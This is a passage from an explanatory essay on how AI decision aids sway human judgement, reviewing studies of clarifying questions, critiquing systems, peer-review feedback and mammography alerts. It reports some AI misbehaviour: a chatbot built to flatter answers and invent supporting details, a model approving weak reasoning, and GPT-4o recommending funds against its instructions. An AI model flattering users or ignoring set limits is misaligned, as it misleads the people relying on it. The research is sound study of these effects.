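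One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered them through a scripted chatbot that made no comment. A third group used a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said yes to the camera question, this chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

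| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The praise and invented details contributed a lot to the largest figure, so it is weak evidence about the effect of questions alone. The survey and the scripted chatbot are better evidence. Both at least doubled the number of false memories, and the difference between them was small enough to be chance. Their gap with people who had seen no misleading questions narrowed over the week because those people developed more false memories. All three kinds of questioning also made people more confident in their false memories straight afterwards, without affecting their confidence in true ones.

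Chan and colleagues wrote the false details on purpose. An AI that helps with decisions is more likely to introduce one by accident, as the Radboud model did with hemoglobin. If it misreads the notes and asks what the second troponin test showed, a tired doctor might wrongly believe that a second test was done. It is fairly easy to check a question for false presuppositions by comparing each one with the record, but harder to decide whether the question was fair to ask.

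### Choosing the topic and the order

In one of Khadar and colleagues' conversations, a participant labelled a product review as straightforward rather than sarcastic. The model said it understood, then asked whether any parts of the review could be read as sarcastic or ironic. The participant found one and later changed the label. The question contained no false information and the participant did the searching, but the question prompted them to look only for evidence of sarcasm or irony. Asking for the best evidence on each side would have been more balanced.

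The usual defence of such a question is that the person had already considered the other side. That is reasonable for a reviewer whose job is to challenge a draft, but the person still learns which way the challenge points. An AI that only asks questions reveals its conclusion through its choice of topic, just as it does when it flags an omission or chooses which true remarks to make.

When the AI asks several questions, their order matters too. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes an assistant that responds to a request for a restaurant by asking about meat or fish, then style, then budget. Each question is reasonable, yet the user may feel that the assistant chose the restaurant. The user still makes the final choice, but only from the options the earlier questions left.

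Shuffling the questions keeps one topic from always coming first, but random order can also help an assistant steer users, so it doesn't show that a product is neutral. Banchio's research with colleagues at Stanford and Reddit suggests that an assistant that doesn't know what a user wants steers more effectively if it varies its questions and recommendations. Banchio gives the example of a waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish. Some customers go along with the suggestion, but others ignore it and choose for themselves.

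Questions can also change opinions on matters that have no correct answer. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on American political issues with 5,000 participants. In one, an AI used Socratic dialogue to get people to set out the arguments for their own views. People with extreme positions on gun regulation based on mental health moderated them more than those who instead wrote reflectively or had an AI correct their grammar.

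Whether this counts as steering depends on how it happened. People who lay out their arguments and find them weaker than expected have changed their views by weighing the evidence themselves. But a platform that wants its users to be more moderate can now choose Socratic questions for that reason, and users who only ever defend their own position are unlikely to notice that anyone wanted them to change it.

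### Checking less after being asked

People may also become less careful because an AI has asked them something. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is That Clear?* using clarifying questions, which many assistants now ask to find out what a user wants before answering. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half got the AI's answer straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

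Each person worked through three decisions, each with three strict requirements. The AI's answer met all the requirements in one decision and broke exactly one requirement in each of the other two. In a task about a smart lock, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The AI could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to do it themselves, the faulty answer respected that choice but recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks. Anyone could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

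| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Reading time fell by 0.54 standard deviations and evaluation time by 0.42. Overall acceptance rose from 46% to 60%, an effect of 0.38. These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions, and they came from only two short questions per decision.

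With questions, people accepted more mistakes, mainly on the points the AI had asked about. Without questions, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged 57% of the time. With questions, they left it unchanged 59% of the time if the AI hadn't asked about the point it concerned, and 72% if the AI had. They also named the mistake less often when it was on a point they had discussed, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

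People who had answered questions felt that the AI understood their needs better and felt less need to double-check its answers. Their general trust in the AI was about the same as the other group's, so a survey of trust would have missed the change in behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed part of a task and seen their wishes reflected in the answer, they treat that part as settled. In the smart-lock task, the deadline was still unsettled after the preference had been settled.

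A more favourable explanation for some of this is that the questions let the AI tailor its answer, whereas people in the other group got an answer based on randomly chosen preferences. People have good reason to accept a tailored answer more often, and requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting answer. The share of people who later said they had noticed a particular mistake also fell, from 50% to 40%, but that difference could be chance, so it isn't certain that the questions made people worse at noticing mistakes overall.

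The result bears only indirectly on question-only assistance, where the AI never gives an answer and so people can't accept a wrong one from it. Here the AI asked people about their preferences in order to write a recommendation, which they then checked less carefully. Danry's questions were meant to make people examine an argument, a difference that Zheng and colleagues point out themselves.

They still have their own draft, though, and might check it less carefully after discussing it. Khadar's experiment gives some reason for concern. Across both tasks, the share of labels that people felt very sure about rose from 57.5% to 85.3%, even though accuracy on the sentences with a known answer reached only 64.8%. One participant felt more confident because the chatbot had understood the reasoning behind the label, which suggested that other people would too. The model's most common type of message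 approved the person's label, and some participants complained that it approved weak reasoning or felt like an echo chamber.

A doctor could likewise explain to an AI why the chest pain must be muscular, get a friendly acknowledgement, and become surer of the diagnosis without learning anything about the patient. To help prevent this, the AI could leave out the approval. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants that do give answers follow them with a question that sends the user back to a specific requirement. In the smart-lock task, the assistant would ask the user to compare the installation date with the deadline, rather than ask whether the plan looks good.

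## What happens when the AI comments on the person's own reasoning?

The Radboud prototype produced its questions without knowing the clinician's reasoning. Other systems ask people for both a decision and their reasons, so that the AI can comment on the reasons.

Software that comments on a user's own solution has been called a "critic" since 1986, according to *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006). A critiquing system receives both the problem and the user's solution, whereas an expert system receives only the problem and produces a solution that users must accept or reject without having helped to build it. A differential critic works out its own solution and comments on where the user's differs. An analytical critic checks the user's solution against rules and may have no solution of its own to reveal. In the chest-pain case, a rule that an early troponin test needs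 repeating would be enough to flag the gap, without any estimate of whether the man is having a heart attack.

Some of the best early evidence comes from blood banks, where technologists work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains. In 1999, Guerlain and colleagues compared two groups of technologists on four such cases. One group used a system that critiqued their work, and the other had no decision support. The group with the critiques misdiagnosed far fewer cases. It also did better on a case that the system's knowledge didn't fully cover, though this result was only a trend. People usually struggle to recover when a program that does part of their reasoning goes wrong, but Guerlain and colleagues point out that users of a critiquing system do the task themselves and get comments as they work. Because the study compared critiques only with no decision support, it can't show that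 critiques work better than recommendations.

### Testing an argument about a house

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) compares critiques with recommendations. Its system, AI-Assisted Critical Thinking (AACT), looks for three faults in a person's argument: it leaves out something important (incompleteness), it rests on something that doesn't really support it (unreliability), or there is a good argument for a different answer (conflict). These faults come from a 1990s model of how people make tactical decisions under time pressure.

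The task was to judge from eight facts about a house in Ames, Iowa, whether its sale price was low (under $100,000), medium, or high (over $200,000). In Tian and colleagues' example of how the system works, someone answers "high", gives the 2,097-square-foot living area and good overall condition as reasons, and reports 76% confidence.

A statistical model trained on past sales then estimates how likely a high price is if one knows only those two facts. The model needs all eight facts to make a prediction, so the system fills in the other six from houses in its data, does this 5,000 times, and averages the predictions. The result is 67%. Next, the system changes the argument one fact at a time and sees how far the 67% moves. If *A* is the person's set of reasons and *f* is a fact they left out, it calculates

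*P*(high | *A* with *f*) − *P*(high | *A*).

It does the same for each reason the person did give, this time taking the reason out. In the study, a change of more than 4 percentage points counted as large enough to matter. The numbers in the first row of this table are from Tian and colleagues' example. Those in the other rows are invented to show the remaining tests.

| Fault | What the system tries | Model's confidence | What it reports |
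|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Add "three bedrooms" | "High" goes from 67% to 78% | A missing fact that supports the answer |
| Incompleteness | Add "average kitchen" | "High" goes from 67% to 55% | A missing fact that weakens the answer |
| Unreliability | Remove "good condition" | "High" goes from 67% to 73% | A reason that may not support the answer |
| Conflict | Use only the kitchen and the age of the house | "Medium" gets 70% | Another answer might be possible |

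To find a conflict, the system picks out the facts that most favour another price band. It reports them if the model, given only those facts, assigns that band a probability above one in three, which is the probability of picking it at random.

AACT starts with the reasons that the model supports, then moves on to missing facts, unreliable reasons and conflicts. For a missing fact, it first has the person estimate how much their own confidence would change if they added it to their argument. In the example, the person moves a slider from 76% to 79%. AACT then shows that its own confidence in their answer would rise by 11 points. It also shows how much having three bedrooms changes the share of matching houses in the sales data that sold for a high price, which is 2.5 points here. After each stage, the person can revise the answer, the reasons or the confidence, and the next stage works from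 the revised version.

In this example, the person's estimate of 3 points is much closer to the data than the model's 11, so a careful user would have grounds to discount the model's comment. This check is limited because the model learned from the same data. The comments also can't go beyond the eight facts, so someone who thinks the house was expensive because of its street can't say so, and AACT can't respond. But AACT fills in fixed sentences rather than writing with a language model, so it can't invent a fact as the Radboud model did with hemoglobin.

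### Fewer shared mistakes and fewer right answers

Tian and colleagues randomly assigned 402 people to work alone or with one of three kinds of AI help. One group got the model's recommendation, with its reasons and confidence. Another saw the evidence for and against each price band, without a prediction. The third used AACT. Everyone with AI help recorded a draft judgement before receiving it. They had help with ten houses, and the model's prediction was right for eight.

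| | Recommendation | AACT |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's answer after starting with a different one | 41% | 24% |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 67% | 54% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right (under-reliance) | 20% | 28% |
| Mental demand, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People who saw recommendations and people who saw evidence for and against were more accurate than people working alone. AACT's users did not differ significantly in accuracy from any other group. When Tian and colleagues gave the three price bands equal weight, none of the groups differed significantly. This suggests the AI helped mostly with medium-priced houses, which made up 63% of the data.

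The reliance figures help explain why AACT didn't raise accuracy. The model was right on about 80 of every 100 houses. People who saw its recommendation agreed with it on 64 of those, and AACT's users on about 58, which is 6 fewer right answers. On the 20 houses the model got wrong, AACT's users made the same mistake about 11 times, compared with 13 for the recommendation group. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model every time. At the same rates, AACT would lead to more right answers than the recommendation only if the model were right less than about 62% of the time. Even that assumes that everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer found the right one, although there were two other answers to choose from.

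Calling the 54% over-reliance is also odd, because AACT's users never saw the model's prediction. The measure counts anyone whose final answer matches the model's wrong one, including people who made the same mistake on their own. Tian and colleagues report it only for the three groups with AI help, so AACT may have protected people from the model's mistakes or just exposed them to fewer. Each person also saw only two houses that the model got wrong.

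AACT reduced over-reliance mainly among people who knew something about the housing market, had a university degree or said they were very familiar with AI. The last group did worst when working alone or with recommendations. These comparisons come from splitting the sample in several ways, so some differences may be due to chance. Most people disliked the extra work. Of the 102 AACT users who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would have preferred a direct recommendation, and 22 preferred AACT. Some of the 22 liked having to think for themselves first. Critics mentioned confusion, too much information and new doubts about their own answers.

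### How much of the answer shows through

AACT withholds the model's prediction but shows people how the model's confidence in their answer would change. A single comment like this may not reveal which answer the model favors. If the average kitchen cuts the model's confidence in "high" from 67% to 55%, the user learns that the kitchen counts against "high". But "high" is still the most likely answer, and the other five facts could raise or lower the model's confidence again. AACT reports only the change, so the user can't tell whether confidence fell from 67% to 55% or from 45% to 33%.

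Several comments together reveal more about the model's view than a single comment does. AACT skips any stage in which it finds no fault, so someone who gets only agreement and extra supporting facts can infer that the model probably shares their view. If they are wrong, those comments will make them more confident in the mistake. At the conflict stage, AACT comes close to recommending an answer, because it gives an alternative and the model's confidence in it.

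But that figure can mislead. With no facts about a house, the model would give "medium" a chance of about 63%, because most houses in the data sold for a medium price. Choosing the facts that most favour "medium" should push the figure higher, and the threshold for reporting a conflict is only one in three. So almost anyone who answers "high" or "low" will be told that "medium" is possible, even when the model's own prediction matches theirs. A user who doesn't know this could take "70% confident in medium" as the model's overall prediction.

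Tian and colleagues didn't ask people to guess the withheld prediction, which would have measured the leakage directly, so the switch rates are indirect evidence. When AACT's users initially disagreed with the model, they switched to its hidden answer 24% of the time. Some would have switched after a second look without any comments, but the study had no comparison group that revised its answers unaided. Still, the comments seem to have influenced people much less than the recommendation, which 41% followed.

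### Arguing both sides, or always the other side

The group that saw evidence for and against each price band switched to the model's hidden answer 39% of the time, almost as often as the group that saw the answer. Withholding a recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will switch to it less often. The model reaches its prediction by adding up a contribution from each fact, so showing people which facts count for and against each price band gives them much of what they need to work out the prediction.

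The display may have steered them, or they may have been responding sensibly to good evidence, since the model was right about four houses in five. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether people moved less when the evidence was weak or the model was wrong.

This format implements evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023. In the chest-pain case, it would list the evidence for and against a strained muscle, a heart attack and a blood clot in the lung, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues used the format in a tool for investigating computer intrusions. But their experiment tested the tool's suggestions about which information to look at, so it doesn't show whether the format itself helped.

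Tian and colleagues summarise two other studies that give the format some support. Le and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance, and Ma and colleagues found that it improved accuracy when the AI performed poorly. Ma and colleagues also tested an AI that argued only against the user's answer, and found that each kind of help had its own strengths and weaknesses. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, caution that the task, a simple text classification, may hide complications that arise in real decisions.

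An AI that always argues against the person's draft is a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues had a language model play this role in group decisions, arguing against either the majority's view or an AI's recommendation. A devil's advocate needs to know the draft in order to oppose it, whereas evidence for and against every option can stay the same whatever the person has decided. If the AI opposes every draft, the person can't tell what it would have concluded from the fact that it objects, though they might be able to tell from the strength of its arguments.

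The drawback of a devil's advocate is that it attacks right drafts as hard as wrong ones. If doctors get 70 of 100 drafts right, accuracy improves only if the share of wrong drafts they correct is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the share of right drafts they change to wrong. For doctors who get 95 right, it has to be more than 19 times as high. A devil's advocate therefore suits tasks that people often get wrong, or cases where they can easily tell a strong objection from a weak one. People also need to know that it always objects, or they may take a routine objection to a good plan as a sign that the AI found something wrong with it.

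Another problem, according to Tian and colleagues, is that these systems usually build the opposing case from the AI's own analysis rather than the person's reasons. A doctor who has already ruled out a blood clot for a good reason may have to read the argument for one anyway.

### Comments inside a written plan

With AACT, people give their reasons by ticking facts on a list, which wouldn't work for decisions that depend on goals, trade-offs or unusual circumstances. With ExtendAI, a system by Reicherts and colleagues, people write out an investment plan and their reasoning, then get the same text back with comments in bold between their sentences. One participant planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds. ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and asked why the participant wouldn't diversify, an option they hadn't considered.

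The researchers instructed GPT-4o, the language model behind ExtendAI, to point out blind spots without recommending specific funds, but in early tests it sometimes recommended them anyway. Even a comment that names no fund can favour a conclusion, because the instructions also told the model to address diversification, risk and overlap between funds. Those priorities suited the cautious, long-term investor that participants had to imagine, but some participants wanted to react to the latest market news and tended to dismiss the comments as too general.

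Twenty-one people used both ExtendAI and RecommendAI, which lists funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, 23% of their final trades weren't in their original plan. With RecommendAI, the AI had suggested 45% of their trades. These figures don't show that ExtendAI had half as much influence. People may depart from a plan for their own reasons, and they may have wanted a recommended fund before the AI mentioned it. ExtendAI could also have strengthened their commitment to a trade they had already planned, which the 23% wouldn't include.

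People's feelings about their decisions differed more between the two systems. With RecommendAI, 86% felt confident before seeing how their investments performed, but only 43% were satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people understood the risks better with ExtendAI, or felt less responsible for decisions that RecommendAI had shaped. The study had few participants and no tests of statistical significance, so a larger study would need to check these explanations. Participants spent about twice as long on the task with ExtendAI (17 minutes, compared with 9), largely because they had to write out their reasons. They split almost evenly over which system they preferred.

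Some participants used ExtendAI's comments mainly for reassurance. One noticed that they had been looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and another expected to become overconfident if the AI agreed. Participants who were still undecided seemed to benefit most, while those with a detailed plan tended to defend it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) concludes from the same experiment that a comment can come too late if the person has already settled on a plan.

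### Twenty thousand peer reviews

The largest experiment on comments about people's reasoning took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference where reviewers score each submitted paper and write an assessment of it. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of the nearly 45,000 reviews to receive AI comments, and about 19,000 received them. Reviewers saw the comments about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore them. The submitted paper's authors and the other reviewers did not see the comments.

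The AI, a chain of five language-model steps, could only ask for more detail where a criticism was vague, point to a passage of the paper that might already answer an objection, or ask a reviewer to rephrase an unprofessional remark. The researchers didn't show it the reviewer's scores, and told it not to comment on any remark that mentioned a score. They also didn't want it to add new ideas to the review. One step checked quotations against the paper and removed trivial complaints.

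| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their text | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% leaves out reviews that the AI considered good enough to need no comments. If we include every review the researchers selected for feedback, the share is at least 22%, still more than twice the rate without feedback. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review to the original in 89% of 100 pairs. But the pairs came only from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions.

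The judgements themselves changed little. Slightly more reviewers changed a score before the authors replied, but neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups. With about 3,850 papers in one group and 7,700 in the other, the data rule out a large effect on decisions but not a small one. They are compatible with anything from a slight fall in acceptances to a rise of about 3 percentage points.

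A small effect would be plausible because the comments applied mainly to criticism. In the examples Thakkar and colleagues gave the AI, reviewers have to name similar work if they call a paper unoriginal, and soften the claim if they write that a method will "NEVER" work. They don't have to justify praise in any of the examples. Making criticism harder to write than praise could make reviewers slightly more lenient, even if every comment is fair. The slightly higher acceptance rate fits this explanation, but it could easily be chance.

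The AI also seldom tested whether a criticism was correct. It could point out a misunderstanding only if it could quote the passage that settled the matter, so it rarely did, and in most comments it asked for more detail. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI can improve how people explain a judgement without changing the judgement much. It is weaker evidence about comments that expose a serious mistake, when we would often hope the person changes their mind.

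Even when a comment answered an objection, the reviewer didn't always drop it. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI replied that the paper appeared to report results for Llama 2 and asked whether this settled the question. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

In another case, a reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The AI suggested asking the authors to discuss others and gave two example questions. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors received the AI's questions as if they were the reviewer's own.

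## Do alerts about missed findings leave a radiologist's reading independent?

Breast screening is a good test of whether an AI can catch human errors because a biopsy can prove that a radiologist missed a cancer, whereas nobody can prove that a peer reviewer's score was wrong. Screening already relies on independent judgement, too. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI can analyse the same scan and point out a spot the two radiologists overlooked. The independence of their readings depends largely on when they learn of the AI's findings.

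### An alert after the reading

PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, included an alert that comes after the radiologist's reading. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed its scans from July 2021 to February 2023 in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. For each scan, a radiologist could use the site's usual software or a viewer made by Vara, a German company that employed some of the study's authors.

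The viewer has a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the scan and decides whether it is suspicious. If the radiologist calls it normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the viewer shows an alert and marks the region. The radiologist then changes the decision or rejects the alert. The developers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of scans would count as highly suspicious.

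The alert gives the radiologist a specific place to look again, as an omission flag would. But it appears only when the AI disagrees, so it also reveals the AI's verdict. At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women:

| Step | Women | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
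| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, so they weren't simply obeying them. Alerts were rare, at one for every 117 women, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. About 38% of the recalls prompted by alerts ended in a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in this group. The false alarms that radiologists accepted led to 536 conference discussions that didn't result in a recall, and to recalls of 337 women who did not have cancer.

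Eisemann and colleagues may slightly overstate the effect of the alerts when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. An alert counted as accepted if the radiologist who saw it changed their assessment, whatever the other radiologist had decided, so some of these women might have reached the conference anyway. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become dangerous. It made up 30% of the cancers found through alerts but 19% of all cancers in the study, so some correct alerts may have led to unnecessary treatment.

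Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If radiologists had accepted and rejected alerts at random, about 19% of the rejected ones, or roughly 220, would have been cancers, the same rate as among the accepted ones. With perfect judgement, they would have rejected no alerts that marked a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers among the rejected alerts over two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the 52% rejection rate is evidence that radiologists judged the alerts independently, but not that they judged them well.

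Emergency doctors accepted a similar alert somewhat more often in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a simulation study by Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026). The 231 doctors checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air around the lung, and gave an answer before seeing the AI's marks. In 339 cases where a doctor had missed a subtle pneumothorax, the doctor chose to order a CT scan after the alert 211 times (62%). But the researchers used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so the doctors never saw a wrong alert.

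### A label before the reading

Vara's viewer also puts a "normal" label on scans that the AI rates as clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists see this label in their list of cases before they open the scan. The AI gave this label to 59% of scans in the group whose radiologists used the viewer. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan labelled "normal", 30 seconds for an unclassified one, and 99 seconds for one that the AI rated as highly suspicious.

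The difference between 16 and 30 seconds doesn't prove that the label made anyone careless, because scans without suspicious features are quicker to read anyway. The researchers couldn't time readings in the usual software, so there is nothing to compare the 16 seconds with. They did, however, run the AI on every scan, including those that both radiologists read in the usual software. This makes it possible to compare what happened to scans that the AI considered normal:

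| Scans the AI rated normal | At least one radiologist used the viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Had a biopsy | 53 per 100,000 | 80 per 100,000 |
| Cancer found | 13 per 100,000 | 23 per 100,000 |

Almost the same share of scans went to a conference in both groups, whereas the viewer group's share should have been lower if the label had made radiologists clear scans too readily. Yet the viewer group's rate of cancers found was only about half as high, with 20 cancers instead of the roughly 36 expected at the comparison group's rate. The counts are small enough that chance could explain the gap, and the groups weren't randomly assigned. Some radiologists in the comparison group had also seen the label in the list before they switched to the usual software, which would hide part of any effect.

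Even if the label does reduce radiologists' attention, there is a good reason for that, because labelled scans rarely contain cancer. Doctors found cancer in 0.013% of the labelled scans in the viewer group and 1.6% of the unlabelled ones. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the labelled scans, the viewer group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, with 15% fewer recalls. They suggest that the label may help by exploiting automation bias, because radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman when the AI has called her scan normal. Using the label this way deliberately steers radiologists, and the benefits may well justify it. But radiologists found the 20 cancers in labelled scans only because they disagreed with the label.

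Even with the safety net, the first reading isn't completely free of the AI's influence, because a radiologist who opens an unlabelled scan already knows that the AI has not cleared it.

Some radiologists read the labelled scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more than its share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues call this reading behaviour bias, and they had to change their planned analysis because of it. The radiologists had practical reasons for switching, since the viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and annotations didn't transfer well between programs when colleagues met in a conference.

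To address this, the researchers weighted the scans so that both groups had the same mix of radiologists and AI ratings. After weighting, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The unweighted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. When the researchers ran the same analysis on a pretend intervention, the difference was only 0.8%, which suggests that the weighting corrected most of the bias.

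But even a perfect correction would only measure the effect of the whole viewer. It is unclear whether the safety net accounts for most of the extra cancers, even though radiologists found 204 cancers after alerts, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. The label may have prevented some detections or freed up time that led to others, and the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000. Isolating the safety net's effect would require a trial in which everyone used the same viewer and alerts were switched on for a random half of the scans.

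### When the AI marks nothing

Many other systems show their marks while the radiologist is reading. The radiologist can then also see which areas the AI left unmarked, and may take them as safe. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found this in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They were studying computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed, and didn't tell the readers.

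The readers recalled so few of the cancers that Alberdi and colleagues recruited 19 others to read the same mammograms without the software, to check whether the cancers were just hard to see.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 on mammograms with no marks | 21% | 46% |

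Many of the cancers were hard to see, but the readers with CAD still did worse than those without it. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone when there were no marks. That doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because their *d′*, which measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, was also lower on unmarked mammograms (about 0.75 versus 1.07).

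The two groups contained different readers, and the researchers couldn't assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, even though the marks should have helped. That gap could be chance, but these readers might have been slightly less skilled, in which case the software caused only part of the difference on unmarked cancers.

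Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could lead readers to end their search early, or to notice something odd but decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. Telling readers to look harder wouldn't prevent the second error, which matters for the design of alerts. The researchers had told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, but didn't require them to record a decision at that point. With PRAIM's safety net, the radiologist has to decide before an alert can appear.

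Readers have some reason to be reassured when a mammogram has no marks. The software found about 90% of cancers in earlier tests, but it also put an average of two marks on each case, so a mammogram with no marks was unusual and probably normal. But readers may not notice when the software gets worse. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks had been more useful than in an earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones, even though the software had missed two-thirds of the cancers this time.

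More than 20 years later, a similar experiment with modern AI produced the drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39% that AuntMinnie reported (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, 2026). The ten readers worked for the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. The drop occurred in the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer. In 14 others, the AI had marked something harmless.

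In the 14 healthy women whose scans had false marks, however, readers correctly decided against recall 39% of the time with AI, up from 21% without it. One reason may be that the AI scored each mark out of 100 and showed marks with scores as low as 10. A low score may reassure readers in the same way as no mark. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman's scan in which the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading without AI, but only two did with it.

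Everyone read without AI first, so the readers might simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which would explain both results. The eye-tracking is some evidence against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers found changes in how readers searched only when the AI was wrong. For the cancers it missed, readers' eyes stopped to examine a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. That 6% decrease seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. It seems more likely that readers saw many of these cancers and judged them harmless, the second of the two ways that Alberdi and colleagues proposed.

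The AI in this experiment missed 14 of 40 cancers, far more than a good system would in practice. A better AI would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would also give people more reason to trust it when it marked nothing. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice if its performance declined after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on cases from its own population.

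Correct marks can also draw attention away from the rest of an image. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes research in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has found everything important, but it makes anything the AI missed easier to overlook.

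Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether it helps to show AI marks only when the radiologist asks for them. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, once without AI, once with marks visible from the start, and once with marks that appeared when they clicked a button. Gommers measured accuracy as the chance that a radiologist would give a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing would score 0.5.

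| AI output | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (102 cases) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Wrong (48 cases) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The scores in the bottom row are below 0.5 because these were cancers that looked harmless and healthy breasts that looked suspicious. Wrong AI output made radiologists do even worse on these cases, including when they had to click to see the AI's marks. But the on-request version hid only the marks. The AI's overall rating of the scan (low, intermediate or elevated) appeared as soon as the radiologist opened it. Gommers says that researchers still need to test hiding the rating. Three of the nine radiologists said they would have preferred to see the rating only on request.

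AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a study whose researchers suggest that radiologists may need to record a draft judgement of each scan. They also argue that cognitive bias may have contributed more than people realise to the earlier failure of CAD, which most accounts blame on technical limits.

### Keeping the readings apart

Another option is to hide the AI's output from the first readers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each scan without access to the AI's results. A scan went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or if the AI gave it the highest of ten risk scores.

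The radiologists' own readings led to the detection of 105 cancers, and the AI's flags added 10 more. But the number of scans the conference had to discuss rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The number of extra cancers per 1,000 women was similar to PRAIM's, but the amount of work was very different:

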